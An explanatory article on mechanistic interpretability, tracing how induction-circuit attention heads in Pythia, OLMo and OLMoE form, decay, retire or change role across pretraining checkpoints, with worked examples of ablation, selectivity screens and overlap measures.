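# Attention heads that lose or change their function during pretraining

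## Attention heads, the induction circuit and training checkpoints

A language model acquires most of its abilities during pretraining, the long first stage of training in which it learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a large body of text. Nearly all language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers. Each layer has attention heads, which carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a feed-forward network, which processes each token separately. Researchers have found heads with specific functions, such as attending to the token just before the current one or to earlier copies of the current token.

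A head that does such a job early in pretraining may no longer do it at the end, but the model can keep the ability because other heads now do the job. This change in the heads responsible for a behaviour the model keeps is called turnover. Much of the evidence for it comes from one small circuit (a set of components that together produce a behaviour), which continues patterns that appeared earlier in the text.

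### What a head computes

At every token position, a transformer keeps a vector of several hundred or several thousand numbers, which starts as an encoding of the token. Each head and each feed-forward network reads this vector and adds the result of its computation to it. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), describes the vector after any layer as the sum of the initial encoding and the outputs of every attention module and feed-forward network up to that point. This running total is usually called the residual stream. Because components only add to it, a head in layer 9 can read what a head in layer 2 wrote, and an experimenter can remove one head's contribution and see what changes.

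A head does two things, and they are separable. First it settles which positions to read from. At the current position t the head computes a query vector q from the residual stream, and at each position s up to and including t it computes a key vector k. The score for the pair is

score(t, s) = qₜ · kₛ / √d

where d is the length of the two vectors. A function known as the softmax turns the scores at position t into positive weights that sum to 1. To say that a head "attends to" position s is to say that s gets a large weight.

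Then the head copies. It computes a value vector v at every position, averages these vectors using the weights, and multiplies the average by an output matrix W, which fixes the form in which the result enters the residual stream:

output(t) = W · Σₛ weight(t, s) vₛ

The query-key part determines where the head reads, and the output-value part determines what it copies from there. The two parts have separate weight matrices, so training can change one while leaving the other nearly unchanged. A plot of a head's attention therefore doesn't show what the head copies.

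### The induction circuit

After "Yesterday Ada Lovelace wrote that Ada", a reader would guess that "Lovelace" comes next, because it followed "Ada" earlier. If each word is one token, the general pattern is A B … A, with B as the prediction. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes a circuit of two heads in different layers that makes this prediction.

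The earlier of the two is a previous-token head. At position 3, "Lovelace", it puts nearly all its attention on position 2 and copies the identity of "Ada" into the residual stream at position 3. The copy goes into a separate part of the vector from the one that encodes the current token, so position 3 now encodes both that its own token is "Lovelace" and that the token before it is "Ada". The head does the same throughout the sequence, so position 4 encodes that the token before it is "Lovelace".

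The induction head sits in a later layer. At position 6, the second "Ada", its query encodes the current token, while its keys come from the "preceded by" marks. The query matches only the key at position 3, so the head attends to "Lovelace" and copies that token's identity to position 6, which raises the probability of "Lovelace" as the next token. The identity of the token at position 3 affects what the head copies but not the attention score, so the rule works for any A and B, including pairs that never occurred together in the training text. Olsson and colleagues test for it on repeated sequences of random tokens, where memorised phrases like "Ada Lovelace" don't help.

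Induction heads need two layers because the attention score for a pair of positions depends only on what the residual stream holds at those two positions, and until some head has run, position 3 holds nothing about position 2. Ordinary one-layer models therefore never form induction heads. Olsson and colleagues tested this reasoning by building transformers in which each key is a trainable mixture of the current position's key and the preceding one's, which supplies the "preceded by" mark without an earlier head. One-layer models with this change learned to use earlier context in a way that normally takes two layers, and two-layer models learned it sooner than usual.

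In very small models, researchers can read the induction circuit directly from the weights. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, trained a two-layer transformer with one head per layer and no feed-forward networks. The first layer's weights made each position attend to the previous one, and the second layer's weights matched the current token against what the first layer had retrieved. They could describe all of training in a simplified version of the model with 19 numbers, three of which made up the induction head. When they allowed only those three to change, the head formed slightly faster.

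Even in two-layer models, the real heads don't fully match the diagram. In a comment published with Olsson and colleagues' article, Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research replaced the heads' attention scores with idealised ones. He then measured how much this reversed the increase in loss (the model's average prediction error) caused by removing each head. For the previous-token head, the ideal pattern recovered 99% of the difference. For the induction head, a simple rule of attending to exact A B … A matches and to the first token recovered about 65%, and adding longer matches recovered another 10%. He doesn't explain the remaining quarter.

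An induction head can produce the same behaviour with a different helper. In GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, Olsson and colleagues saw evidence of what they call a "pointer-arithmetic" mechanism. A duplicate-token head at the second "Ada" attends back to the first "Ada" and copies its position, 2, into the residual stream at position 6. The induction head then builds its query from that position shifted forward by one, attends to position 3, and copies "Lovelace" as before. This helper works at the current token and changes the induction head's query, whereas the previous-token head works at B and changes the key. The mechanism requires position information in the residual stream, which GPT-2 adds at the start. Olsson and colleagues rule the mechanism out for the models they trained, which do not add this information.

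### Heads that rest on the first token

Many heads in a trained model seem far less useful because they put most of their attention on the first token, whatever the text. These are called attention-sink heads, or BOS heads in some papers, after the beginning-of-sequence marker that often comes first. Xu (2026), in *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, credits the first term to Xiao and colleagues, who described the phenomenon in 2024.

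Heads may attend to the first token because the softmax makes their weights sum to 1, so a head with nothing to match must still attend to something. The first token is visible from every later position, and if its value vector is small, a head that attends there adds almost nothing to the residual stream. On this account, the head is in effect switched off. Scherlis's approximation fits this idea rather well, since his rule for a working induction head includes attention to the first token alongside the matches. A head that attends to the first token on one text may therefore have a different function on another, so its attention on a few sentences isn't enough to classify it as a sink. When sinks form during pretraining, and whether their formation causes other heads to lose their functions, are separate questions.

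### Ablation and activation patching

Attention patterns show where a head reads. To find out whether the model depends on it, researchers intervene.

In an ablation, a researcher replaces a component's output with zero, its average, or its value on another input, then measures how much the behaviour degrades. Olsson and colleagues zeroed the output of one head at a time, mostly in a variant that leaves the attention patterns of later heads unchanged and removes only the head's contribution to what those heads copy. If accuracy falls, the model was using the head, but the size of the fall can be misleading when other components change their outputs in response.

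Activation patching copies a component's activation (the numbers it outputs) from one run of the model into another. For example, one could run the model on the sentence about Ada Lovelace, then on the same sentence with "Byron" in place of "Lovelace", and insert one head's output from the first run into the second. If the prediction moves from "Byron" towards "Lovelace", that output carried the information about which name to repeat.

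### The sudden appearance of induction heads

Olsson and colleagues studied 34 transformers, the largest with 13 billion parameters, using checkpoints, which are copies of a model's weights saved at successive points in training. They measured in-context learning, a model's ability to predict better as it sees more of a text, as the difference in loss between the 50th and the 500th token. Early in training this difference was below 0.15 nats (a nat is a unit of log-probability). Between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, it jumped to about 0.4 and stayed there, in both small and large models. Induction heads appeared abruptly in the same window. The change caused a visible bump in the loss curve, the only one in the run.

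"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" acknowledges that timing alone does not show that induction heads cause the jump in in-context learning. Its causal evidence comes from more than 50,000 ablations, which were feasible only in the small models. In small attention-only models, removing induction heads eliminated almost all in-context learning from the start of the jump to the end of training.

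The article supports less than the usual reading of it, which Xu summarises as induction heads forming at the jump and then persisting. It warns that "a lot could be changing during training" while the in-context learning score stays flat. The small models, the only ones with ablations, were trained on only about 10 billion tokens. The larger models had 14 or 15 checkpoints each, mostly spaced so that the step count doubled from one to the next. A head could lose its function late in a long run without any visible change in the score, and Xu has since reported that some do.

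### Public checkpoints and their spacing

To follow heads through pretraining, researchers need checkpoints from the whole run, but most companies publish only the finished model. Three open suites supply much of the checkpoint data researchers use. Pythia, from the research group EleutherAI, is a set of 16 models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023), in *Pythia*, released 154 checkpoints for each model and trained all of them on data in the same order. The Allen Institute for AI later released OLMo with its training data (Groeneveld, Beltagy and colleagues, 2024, *OLMo*), and then OLMoE (Muennighoff, Soldaini and colleagues, 2024, *OLMoE*). *Output Dilution* (2026), a study of how OLMoE represents moral content, reports 244 checkpoints for that model. A newer release for OLMo-2, used in *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*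 (2026), has much more closely spaced checkpoints from the start of training.

| Model | Earliest checkpoint after the first training step | Spacing | Last checkpoint | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 2 million tokens | doubling up to step 512, then every 2.1 billion tokens | 300 billion | Biderman and colleagues |
| OLMo 1B | 2 billion (July 2024 version) | about 4 billion (first release) | 3 trillion (July 2024 version) | Xu; Groeneveld and colleagues |
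| OLMoE | 20 billion | about 21 billion | 5.1 trillion | *Output Dilution* |
| OLMo-2 1B, early training | about 2 billion | about 2 billion | 76 billion | *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* |

Pythia has one checkpoint inside the window of 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, at 4.2 billion. OLMoE has none. Its first public checkpoint comes at 20 billion tokens, twice the entire training length of the small models in which Olsson and colleagues ran their ablations. The window may fall elsewhere for a different model trained on different data, but OLMoE's public checkpoints don't show what happened to its heads during those first 20 billion tokens.

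In practice the gaps are wider still, because analysing a checkpoint takes computing time and few studies use them all. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025), a study of how heads help with ambiguous words, analysed all 154 checkpoints of a 14-million-parameter Pythia model but only 20 of the 410-million one. Xu used ten or fewer per model, and two neighbouring checkpoints in the OLMo sample lie at 117 and 264 billion tokens. A head could change function and change back between those two without being detected. Anyone can repeat the measurements on these suites, which is not true of most private runs. Pythia also has nine further runs from different random starting weights, so researchers can check whether a head's history is typical or specific to one run.

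Pythia and OLMo both use rotary position embeddings, which rotate the queries and keys inside each head according to position and add no position vector to the residual stream. A duplicate-token head in these models therefore has no such vector to copy, so the pointer-arithmetic route described for GPT-2 is not available in its simple form, though earlier layers might write position into the stream by some other means. Xu treats attention to the earlier A as a regular step of induction and cites Olsson and colleagues for it, but in their account only the pointer-arithmetic route uses that step, and the circuit built on a previous-token head can work without it. Ablation is therefore needed to determine whether duplicate-token heads help with induction in these models.

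### Mixture-of-experts models

Pythia and OLMo are dense models, which use all their parameters for every token, while OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model. Muennighoff and colleagues replaced the feed-forward network in each layer with 64 smaller ones, called experts. For each token, a small learned router scores the experts and selects the top eight, and the layer adds up their outputs, weighted by the router. OLMoE has 6.9 billion parameters but uses only 1.3 billion for each token, about as many as OLMo 1B has in total.

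In a standard mixture-of-experts model, the router chooses only among feed-forward experts, and every token passes through every attention head, as in a dense model. OLMoE and OLMo 1B both have 256 heads. If heads lose or change their function differently in OLMoE, the experts must have their effect indirectly, through what they add to the residual stream, which later heads take as input, and through the gradients (the training signals) that flow back to the heads.

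## What counts as turnover and which fates a head can have

To say that a head has lost its function, one has to determine what stayed the same while the head changed. The model's behaviour, the algorithm behind it, and the heads that carry out the algorithm can each stay the same or change.

In the induction circuit, the behaviour is predicting B after A B … A. The algorithm is the two-step lookup through "preceded by" marks, and the heads are whichever ones perform those steps in a particular model, such as L2·H6 and L5·H1. If L5·H1 stops and L6·H3 takes over its step, the algorithm is unchanged. If the model switches from a previous-token head to the pointer-arithmetic helper, the algorithm changes too, though the predictions may look the same.

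Both examples count as turnover, which requires only that the heads change while the model keeps the behaviour. If the model stops predicting B altogether, the change counts as forgetting rather than turnover.

"Keeps" has to allow for some variation in performance. In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) tracked how well Pythia models choose "is" or "are" to match a subject. They treat the ability as stable after about 2,000 training steps, although Pythia 1B's accuracy later fell by about four percentage points while its average preference for the right verb rose slightly. If "keeps" required constant accuracy, the behaviour wouldn't count as kept, so there would be no turnover in that case.

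The algorithm is harder to observe than the behaviour, but researchers can measure it separately from the heads. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) used sentences like "John and Mary went out, and John handed the keys to", which the model should continue with "Mary". Some heads detect the repeated name, others pass on which name to avoid, and name-mover heads copy the remaining name. For each step, the researchers divided the effect of disabling that step's heads by the effect of disabling every component that could influence the same point. Once the circuit had formed, these ratios stayed steady and generally above 50%, even as individual heads started or stopped performing the steps. This shows that the same types of head remain important in the same order, but the ratios would not reveal a change in how a head of a given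 type computes its output.

### The same head at two checkpoints

L4·H4 at step 1,000 and L4·H4 at step 143,000 are the same head in a simple sense, even if the head's function has changed. It has the same position in the model, and an unbroken series of small training updates connects its earlier query, key, value and output matrices with its later ones.

Two separate runs share no such history. A layer adds up the outputs of its heads, so swapping all the matrices of H2 and H5 in one layer wouldn't change the function the model computes. Which head ends up with which job therefore depends on the random starting weights, and L4·H4 in one run is no more closely related to L4·H4 in another run than to any other head in that run's layer 4.

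Researchers who compare training runs have to match heads by some measure of similarity. In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) trained small models up to 50 times each from different random starts and ran the same prompts through every copy. They paired each head with the head in the same layer of another copy whose attention weights were most similar, on a scale where 1 means identical in shape. In a model with eight layers of eight heads, the average best match was about 1.0 in layer 1 but only 0.70 in layer 5, and middle layers generally had the lowest scores. This method compares only attention weights, and it can pair two heads with the same counterpart. It can identify a head like L4·H4 in a second run, but it can't show what became of L4·H4 itself.

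If two heads in one layer gradually traded all their weights during a training run, the model would compute the same function as before, but both heads would count towards turnover. Turnover therefore depends on the history of the run and can't be determined from the finished model alone.

### Sets of heads and their overlap

A common way to list the heads in a circuit is to screen them by selectivity, which is a head's average attention to the positions a pattern predicts, divided by its average attention to other positions. A head counts as part of the circuit if its selectivity exceeds a threshold, which Xu sets at 50 for induction. In induction, the predicted position is the token after an earlier occurrence of the current token. If a head puts half its attention there and spreads the other half evenly over 100 other positions, each of those gets 0.005, so the head's induction selectivity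 is 100.

Xu screens every head at each checkpoint, which gives a separate set of heads for each one. The alternative is to trace the heads in the final circuit back through earlier checkpoints, but this misses any head that passed the screen early and dropped out before the end.

Call the early set E and the late set L, and write |E| for the number of heads in E. Three measures compare them:

recall = |E ∩ L| / |L|

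precision = |E ∩ L| / |E|

Jaccard overlap = |E ∩ L| / |E ∪ L|

Here E ∩ L contains the heads in both sets, and E ∪ L the heads in at least one. Recall is the share of late heads that were already in the early set. Precision is the share of early heads that are also in the late set. Jaccard overlap accounts for both the heads lost and the heads gained.

Suppose six heads pass the screen early, four pass late, and three pass both times. Recall is 3/4 = 0.75, and precision is 3/6 = 0.5. The two sets contain 6 + 4 − 3 = 7 different heads, so the Jaccard overlap is 3/7, about 0.43. Three heads dropped out and one joined. The three measures satisfy 1/Jaccard = 1/precision + 1/recall − 1, which here gives 2 + 4/3 − 1 = 7/3.

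The same overlap can come from different histories. If three heads pass early and seven pass late, including the original three, the overlap is again 3/7, but no head has dropped out. Precision is 1 and recall is 3/7. Xu reports an overlap of 0.33 for both Pythia 1B and OLMo 1B, and in OLMo the whole difference comes from heads that joined late. High recall by itself can hide losses, since it ignores every early head that later disappears. An early checkpoint may contain most of the final heads and just as many heads that won't last.

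The size of the sets also matters. Two sets of 77 heads drawn at random from the 128 in Pythia 1B would share about 46, for an overlap of about 0.43, the same as 3/7. Random sets of six and four heads would usually share none, so an overlap of 3/7 is strong evidence of continuity in a small circuit but no evidence of it in sets as large as 77. Large sets do occur, since by Xu's count more than half the heads in Pythia 1B end up as attention sinks.

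Measured turnover also depends on which checkpoints are compared. If a circuit of ten heads replaces one head per checkpoint, neighbouring sets share 9 of their 11 distinct heads, an overlap of 0.82, while the first and eleventh sets share none. Tigges and colleagues mainly compare each checkpoint with earlier ones, giving the most recent the greatest weight. *Time Course MechInterp* (Hakimi, Modarressi and colleagues, 2025), a study of how OLMo-7B recalls facts, compares each checkpoint with the final model. The two sets of figures are therefore not directly comparable.

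All of these measures depend on the screen, and a screen for one pattern covers only one step of a circuit. In Xu's *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026), screens for induction and previous-token attention selected no heads in common in Pythia 1B. Yet zeroing the eight previous-token heads cut the model's accuracy on synthetic induction from about 4% to zero, while zeroing random heads from the same layers didn't lower it. The induction screen alone would have missed these eight heads, even though induction depends on them.

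### Pattern, necessity and fate

Determining what became of an individual head requires checking both whether it still has its attention pattern and whether the behaviour still depends on it.

Yao and colleagues answer the second question with a number. Let G be the model's average preference for the right continuation over the wrong one, measured in log-probability. They replace the head's output with its average, measure the preference again, and compute

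necessity = (G − G after ablation) / G

If removing the head lowers the preference from 3 to 1, the head's necessity is 2/3. If the model does better without the head, necessity is negative. Since almost any ablation disturbs a model a little, a head counts as "necessary" here only if removing it harms the behaviour more than removing a random head from the same layer does.

A head that has the pattern and is necessary is the ordinary case, in which the screen and the ablation agree.

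A head can have the attention pattern without being necessary. Another head may supply the same information, or the head's output-value part may have changed so that the head still attends to the right position but copies nothing useful from it.

A head without the pattern can also be necessary, because it helps in some way the screen doesn't test for, such as by performing an earlier step of the same circuit.

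Finally, a head may have neither the pattern nor any measurable importance. Such a head plays no detectable part in this behaviour on these inputs, but it may do something else.

Tigges and colleagues counted a head as part of the circuit only if it scored above 10% on a test of its function and ablating it lowered performance. This is a sensible way to exclude heads that don't belong, but it doesn't distinguish a head that moved to a different step of the circuit from one that left the circuit.

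The two questions describe a head at one checkpoint, whereas a fate is a path from an earlier state to a later one.

| Fate | Earlier checkpoint | Later checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Persistent | has the pattern and is necessary | has the pattern and is necessary |
| Late-joining | has no pattern and is unnecessary | has the pattern and is necessary |
| Retired | has the pattern and is necessary | has lost the pattern and is unnecessary |
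| Moved to another step | has the pattern and is necessary | has a different pattern and is still necessary for the same behaviour |
| Repurposed | serves the old behaviour | is necessary for a different behaviour, for which it was not necessary before |
| Dormant | is active on the test inputs | is idle on the test inputs and active on others |

A head is decaying if it passes the screen early and fails it later, whatever its causal effect. Xu, for instance, reports that the decaying heads in OLMoE include both retired heads and heads that moved to another step. A head that becomes redundant but keeps its pattern still passes the screen, so it isn't a decaying head.

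A head can have more than one of these fates at once. Retirement concerns a single behaviour, so a head can be retired from induction and repurposed for something else. A dormant head looks the same as a retired one until someone tests it on other inputs. The term "retired" therefore makes sense only for a stated behaviour and set of inputs, because no finite number of tests could show that a head is idle on all text.

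### From a failed screen to a departure

It is tempting to reason that a head passed the screen early and fails it now, so it has left the circuit. Besides the two screening results, that inference needs four premises:

1. A head that passes the screen is part of the circuit.
2. A head that loses the pattern on the test inputs has lost it on other inputs too.
3. A head without the pattern contributes nothing to the behaviour.
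4. A head that has stopped contributing will not start again.

In replacement, one head takes over another's function. For example, head X copies "Lovelace" early in training, but later head Y does it, and X attends elsewhere and has no further effect. All four premises can be true in this case, and the conclusion is true. The circuit still performs X's step because Y has taken it over, so a circuit that loses a head does not always lose the step that head performed, though people easily assume it does. In Yao and colleagues' results, the leading head for subject-verb agreement in Pythia 1B changes while the model continues to choose the right verbs.

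Even a replaced head may still serve as a backup. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) removed all the name-mover heads they had found in GPT-2 small, and the model's preference for the right name dropped by only 5% because other heads made up for the loss. Of the eight strongest of these other heads, only four had closely resembled name-mover heads before the removal. Such a head does little in the intact model, so it is fair to call it retired if that doesn't imply that the model couldn't use it.

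Suppose that X and Y both copy "Lovelace" from the start, and either is enough. Both pass the screen. Removing X alone changes nothing, but removing both destroys the behaviour. This casts doubt on the premise that a head that passes the screen belongs to the circuit, because the answer for X depends on whether it is removed alone or together with Y. If X keeps its pattern, it still passes the screen, although the model could do without it. If X loses its pattern, the inference is that X has left the circuit, although X alone was no more necessary before the loss than after it.

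Redundancy among heads can change during training. Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, tested how Pythia 1B predicts closing brackets. At step 32,000, zeroing all eight first-layer heads together lowered the model's preference for the correct bracket by 2.80, but the drops from zeroing each head alone added up to 0.08. At the end of training, the joint drop was 1.56 and the separate drops added up to 1.33. The intact model's preference was practically the same at both points. Someone who ablated one head at a time would conclude that these heads became important late, although the model had depended on them as a group since at least step 8,000.

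In a third case, suppose X continues repeated patterns in any text early in training, but later does so only in program code. The test sequences consist of random tokens, so X fails the screen, and zeroing it on those sequences has no effect, though it is still just as necessary on code. This violates the second premise, that a result on the test inputs holds for all other inputs. Hakimi and colleagues call a head "deactivated" when it has no role in their factual sentences, which is true of nearly 60% of the heads in the final OLMo-7B. Many of those heads may have a role in other text. Small changes to the input can also matter. *Interpretability in the Wild* used one sentence format, and *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) reports that the attention of several heads, especially the name-mover heads, shifts when the prompts change to variants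 of that format.

A head that no longer shows the pattern can still contribute if it has moved to another step. X may stop attending to "Lovelace" and start supplying information that Y needs in order to find it. Zeroing X would then still harm the prediction.

A head can also regain a function it lost. In the bracket task, L7·H4 of Pythia 1B helped the model at step 1,000, worked against the right answer at step 3,000, helped again at step 5,000 and worked against it again at step 32,000. Some of these swings may be noise, but they show how much the conclusion can depend on which checkpoints are compared. Comparing steps 1,000 and 3,000 suggests that the head stopped helping, while a comparison of steps 1,000 and 5,000 misses the change. Hakimi and colleagues also find that many deactivated heads become active again later. It is therefore safe to conclude from a late ablation only that a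 head isn't contributing at that checkpoint. The loss is final for a run only if it is present at the last checkpoint, and further training could still reverse it.

### Why "repurposed" needs evidence of its own

A head that appears to have lost its old function hasn't necessarily gained a new one. It may be effectively inactive, act as a backup, or still do its old job on text that nobody tested.

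A new attention pattern doesn't show that a head has gained a new function. A head's attention weights always sum to 1, so any head that is losing its function acquires a new pattern, even if it only becomes an attention sink.

To show that a head was repurposed, researchers need to find a second behaviour that removing the head harms now but did not harm earlier in training. The earlier comparison matters because the head may have served both behaviours from the start, in which case it lost one function and gained none.

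Testing only the old behaviour can't reveal any of this. *Can Capability Enhancement be Localized?* (2026) gives a proof for a simplified model with three heads and three features, in which training assigns each feature to a head at random. With probability 4/9, the head that carries a particular feature carries neither of the others. In that case, deleting the head lowers the error on task A by about t² and raises the error on task B by about 3t², where t is a constant of the model. Testing only task A would therefore make the head look harmful, even though task B depends on it.

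Hakimi and colleagues describe some components of OLMo-7B as repurposed, based on role labels. They trace which heads contribute to each predicted token and label a head by the tokens it contributes to. A head counts as "general" if it contributes to more than 10% of all tokens on average, and it can receive a narrower label, such as one for the answers to a single kind of question, only if it doesn't qualify as general. A head could contribute to 30% of those answers throughout training while its share of all tokens rises from 9% to 11%. Its label would change from narrow to general, though it would be doing nearly what it did before. Hakimi and colleagues didn't ablate the heads to check for a change in function, which would have taken a lot of compute over 40 checkpoints of a model that size. In their closing discussion they write only that certain heads "may be repurposed".

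## Induction heads that decay in Pythia, OLMo and OLMoE

The most direct evidence on what happens to individual induction heads comes from Xu's *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, a single-author preprint from June 2026 that tracks heads in Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE across their public checkpoints. In both Pythia and OLMoE, three of the five heads that first showed the induction pattern had lost it by the end of pretraining. The three in Pythia no longer contribute measurably to induction, but at least one of the three in OLMoE still does. Xu's explanation for this continued contribution is open to dispute.

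### The test sequences and the screen

Xu tests every head on the same batch of 2,000 sequences of 256 tokens each. Each sequence consists of filler, a pair of tokens A B, more filler, and A again as the last token. Xu draws A and B at random from about 9,900 vocabulary entries, so the model can't predict from ordinary language that B follows A. The model is correct if it ranks B as the most likely next token. A random guess among those entries would be correct about once in 10,000 tries.

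At the final A, Xu measures each head's attention to six kinds of target. Four are the targets of induction, previous-token, duplicate-token and attention-sink heads, and the other two are the current token itself and the tokens two to five places back. A head joins the induction circuit if its selectivity for B is at least 50. With 256 positions in view, a selectivity of 50 means that about 16% of the head's attention goes to B, some forty times an even share. (*Spectral Probe-Circuits* prints a formula that divides by an even share instead of the head's actual attention elsewhere. That formula would cap selectivity at about 255, and Xu reports values well above that.)

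A head can pass the induction screen even if it attends more strongly to something else. This matters because most heads in all three finished models attend heavily to the first token. In Pythia 1B, all eight heads of layer 4 are in the sink class at the last checkpoint, including L4·H4, which has the highest induction selectivity in the model (about 180). If Xu had given each head only its strongest label, L4·H4 would not have been counted as an induction head.

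### How many heads left and how many joined

Xu reruns the screen on every head at each checkpoint, then compares the heads that pass when a model's circuit first forms with those that pass at the last checkpoint. The circuit forms at about 6 billion tokens in Pythia, 10 billion in OLMo and 20 billion in OLMoE, the point where its public checkpoints begin. The Jaccard overlap between the early and final sets is 0.33 in both Pythia and OLMo, and 0.29 in OLMoE.

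The likely head counts follow from these fractions. Pythia's final circuit has three heads. If e heads pass early and s of them are still there at the end, then

s / (e + 3 − s) = 1/3, so e = 4s − 3

This allows one early head with one survivor, five with two, or nine with three. Xu describes three decaying heads in Pythia, which fits only five early heads with two survivors. The same reasoning gives five early heads and two survivors for OLMoE, which has four final heads and three decaying ones. OLMo has three final heads and no clear losses, which leaves one early head that survived.

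| Model | Early heads | Final heads | In both | Lost | Joined | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 5 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2/6 = 0.33 |
| OLMo 1B | 1 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1/3 = 0.33 |
| OLMoE | 5 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2/7 = 0.29 |

Chance does not explain why some heads survive. Random sets of five and three heads drawn from Pythia's 128 would share about 0.12 heads on average, and random sets of five and four from OLMoE's 256 would share about 0.08.

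OLMo's row is the least certain. In Xu's recall figures, two of OLMo's three final heads pass at 10 billion tokens, the supposed point of formation. With two shared heads, the overlap would be 0.33 only if five heads passed at that point, but Xu also reports that OLMo never has five. An overlap of 0.33 would fit a single early head at the 2-billion-token checkpoint, where recall is one third. So either the formation date or the recall figure seems to be wrong.

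OLMo probably lost heads as well, between the two checkpoints compared. At least three of its heads pass the screen by 23 billion tokens. If these were the three heads in the final set, recall would already be complete, but Xu finds complete recall only at the last checkpoint, at about 3 trillion tokens. At least one head that passed at 23 billion tokens must therefore have dropped out later. "Growth without loss" describes OLMo's first and last sets, but not the whole run.

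### Early recall and low overlap

The same preprint reports that the screen finds about two-thirds of the final induction heads after 0.3% to 2% of training. Xu concludes that researchers looking for a circuit don't need the finished model. This seems to imply that the circuit is nearly settled by then, which is hard to reconcile with an overlap of one third.

In Pythia, the screen picks five heads at 6 billion tokens, including two of the three final heads, so recall is 2/3. The other three heads it picks later decay, so precision is only 2/5, which keeps the overlap with the final set low.

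OLMoE reaches the two-thirds mark a little later, at 41 billion tokens. It has two of its four final heads at 20 billion tokens and needs three to reach that mark. (The preprint's text describes the milestone as two of four, which would be only half.) All four first pass at the same time at about 1.7 trillion tokens, a third of the way through training. Pythia has its complete final set by 80 billion of its 300 billion tokens.

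### Individual heads over training

The largest changes are in OLMoE. L7·H15's induction selectivity falls from 165 to 3, so its attention to B drops from roughly 39% to about 1%. L6·H1's selectivity falls from 156 to 1, which is no more than an even share of attention. Both heads now attend to the earlier A instead, with duplicate-token selectivities of 150 and 226.

L10·H2 changes less, falling from 59, just above the threshold, to 20, while its selectivity for the first token reaches 585. This corresponds to about 70% of its attention on the first token, with perhaps 7% still on B. Pythia's three decaying heads, including L5·H7, also become attention sinks and end with first-token selectivities between 83 and 184.

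Other heads become more selective. OLMoE's L9·H8 has a selectivity of 25 when it forms and 165 by the end of training, almost the same as L7·H15's starting value. Xu suggests that many late changes involve heads with selectivity near the threshold of 50, but L9·H8's selectivity rose far too much for that explanation to apply.

L4·H4 in Pythia is a persistent head. Its selectivity rises from below 4 at 1.1 billion tokens to 172 at 6.3 billion, dips to 148, and ends at 182.

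Before L4·H4 showed the induction pattern, its output had already changed. Xu collects the head's output on all 2,000 sequences and measures how many directions the output varies in. If σᵢ is the size of the variation along direction i (a singular value), then

pᵢ = σᵢ² / Σⱼ σⱼ²

participation ratio = exp(−Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ)

The ratio is close to 1 for a head that writes nearly the same thing whatever the input, and 10 for a head whose output varies equally in ten directions. For L4·H4 it rises from 2.6 to 27 between 0.13 and 0.54 billion tokens, when the head attends less to B than to an average position. Its output therefore depends on the content of the sequence well before the head does induction. Xu finds that the ratio rises at or before the threshold crossing in all ten final induction heads of the three models. Since all ten lasted to the end, we can't tell from them whether an early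 rise distinguishes lasting heads from those that decay.

Another result suggests that induction heads can be quite durable. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* examined a 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2 whose training switched from one collection of web text to another. The same five heads passed the induction screen before the switch and 8,000 steps after it. But the model was already well trained, and those steps covered only about half a billion tokens, compared with nearly 300 billion in the Pythia comparison.

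*How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) follows heads in models that gain layers during training by copying existing ones. Most of the strongest final induction heads were further-trained copies of early induction heads, while two came from heads with low initial scores. This count starts from the final heads, so it leaves out any early head that decayed.

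### What removing the heads does

Xu zeroed the decaying heads and measured the change in accuracy, then did the same for four to eight random draws of as many heads from the same layers. The result is a z-score:

z = (change from the tested heads − average change from random heads) / standard deviation of the random changes

Removing OLMoE's L3·H15 lowers accuracy by 3.2 percentage points. Removing a random head from the same layer lowers it by 0.48 points on average, with a standard deviation of 0.48. The loss from removing L3·H15 is therefore about 5.6 standard deviations larger than the random-head average (z ≈ −5.6).

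The table gives Xu's results in percentage points of accuracy. A dash means that the preprint reports no figure.

| Heads removed | Main pattern at the end | Change at formation | Change at the end | z at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, three decaying heads | attention sink | −10.2 | +0.3 | +1.0 |
| Pythia, final circuit | induction | – | −3.8 | −2.9 |
| OLMoE, three decaying heads | mixed | −10.3 | −4.0 | negative, no size given |
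| OLMoE L6·H1 | duplicate-token | – | −3.1 | −5.5 |
| OLMoE L10·H2 | attention sink | – | −0.3 | −1.1 |
| OLMoE, late joiners | induction | −1.7 | −4.3 | negative, no size given |
| OLMoE L3·H15 | duplicate-token throughout | – | −3.2 | −5.6 |

Pythia is the clearest case of retirement. Its three decaying heads contributed 10.2 points at formation, but by the end of training, removing them improves the model's result by a net of about six of the 2,000 sequences. Xu removed all three at once, so the heads can't be hiding a larger effect by covering for one another. This shows only that the heads retired as a group. The preprint has no separate ablations for them, so one of the three may never have mattered much.

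Removing OLMoE's decaying heads as a group still lowers accuracy by 4.0 points, and most of that drop seems to come from L6·H1. By the induction screen, this head has completely stopped doing induction, yet removing it eliminates about two-thirds of the model's remaining accuracy. L10·H2 contributes almost nothing. The heads that passed the screen only later already contributed 1.7 points at formation, so they seem to have helped with induction before they counted as induction heads.

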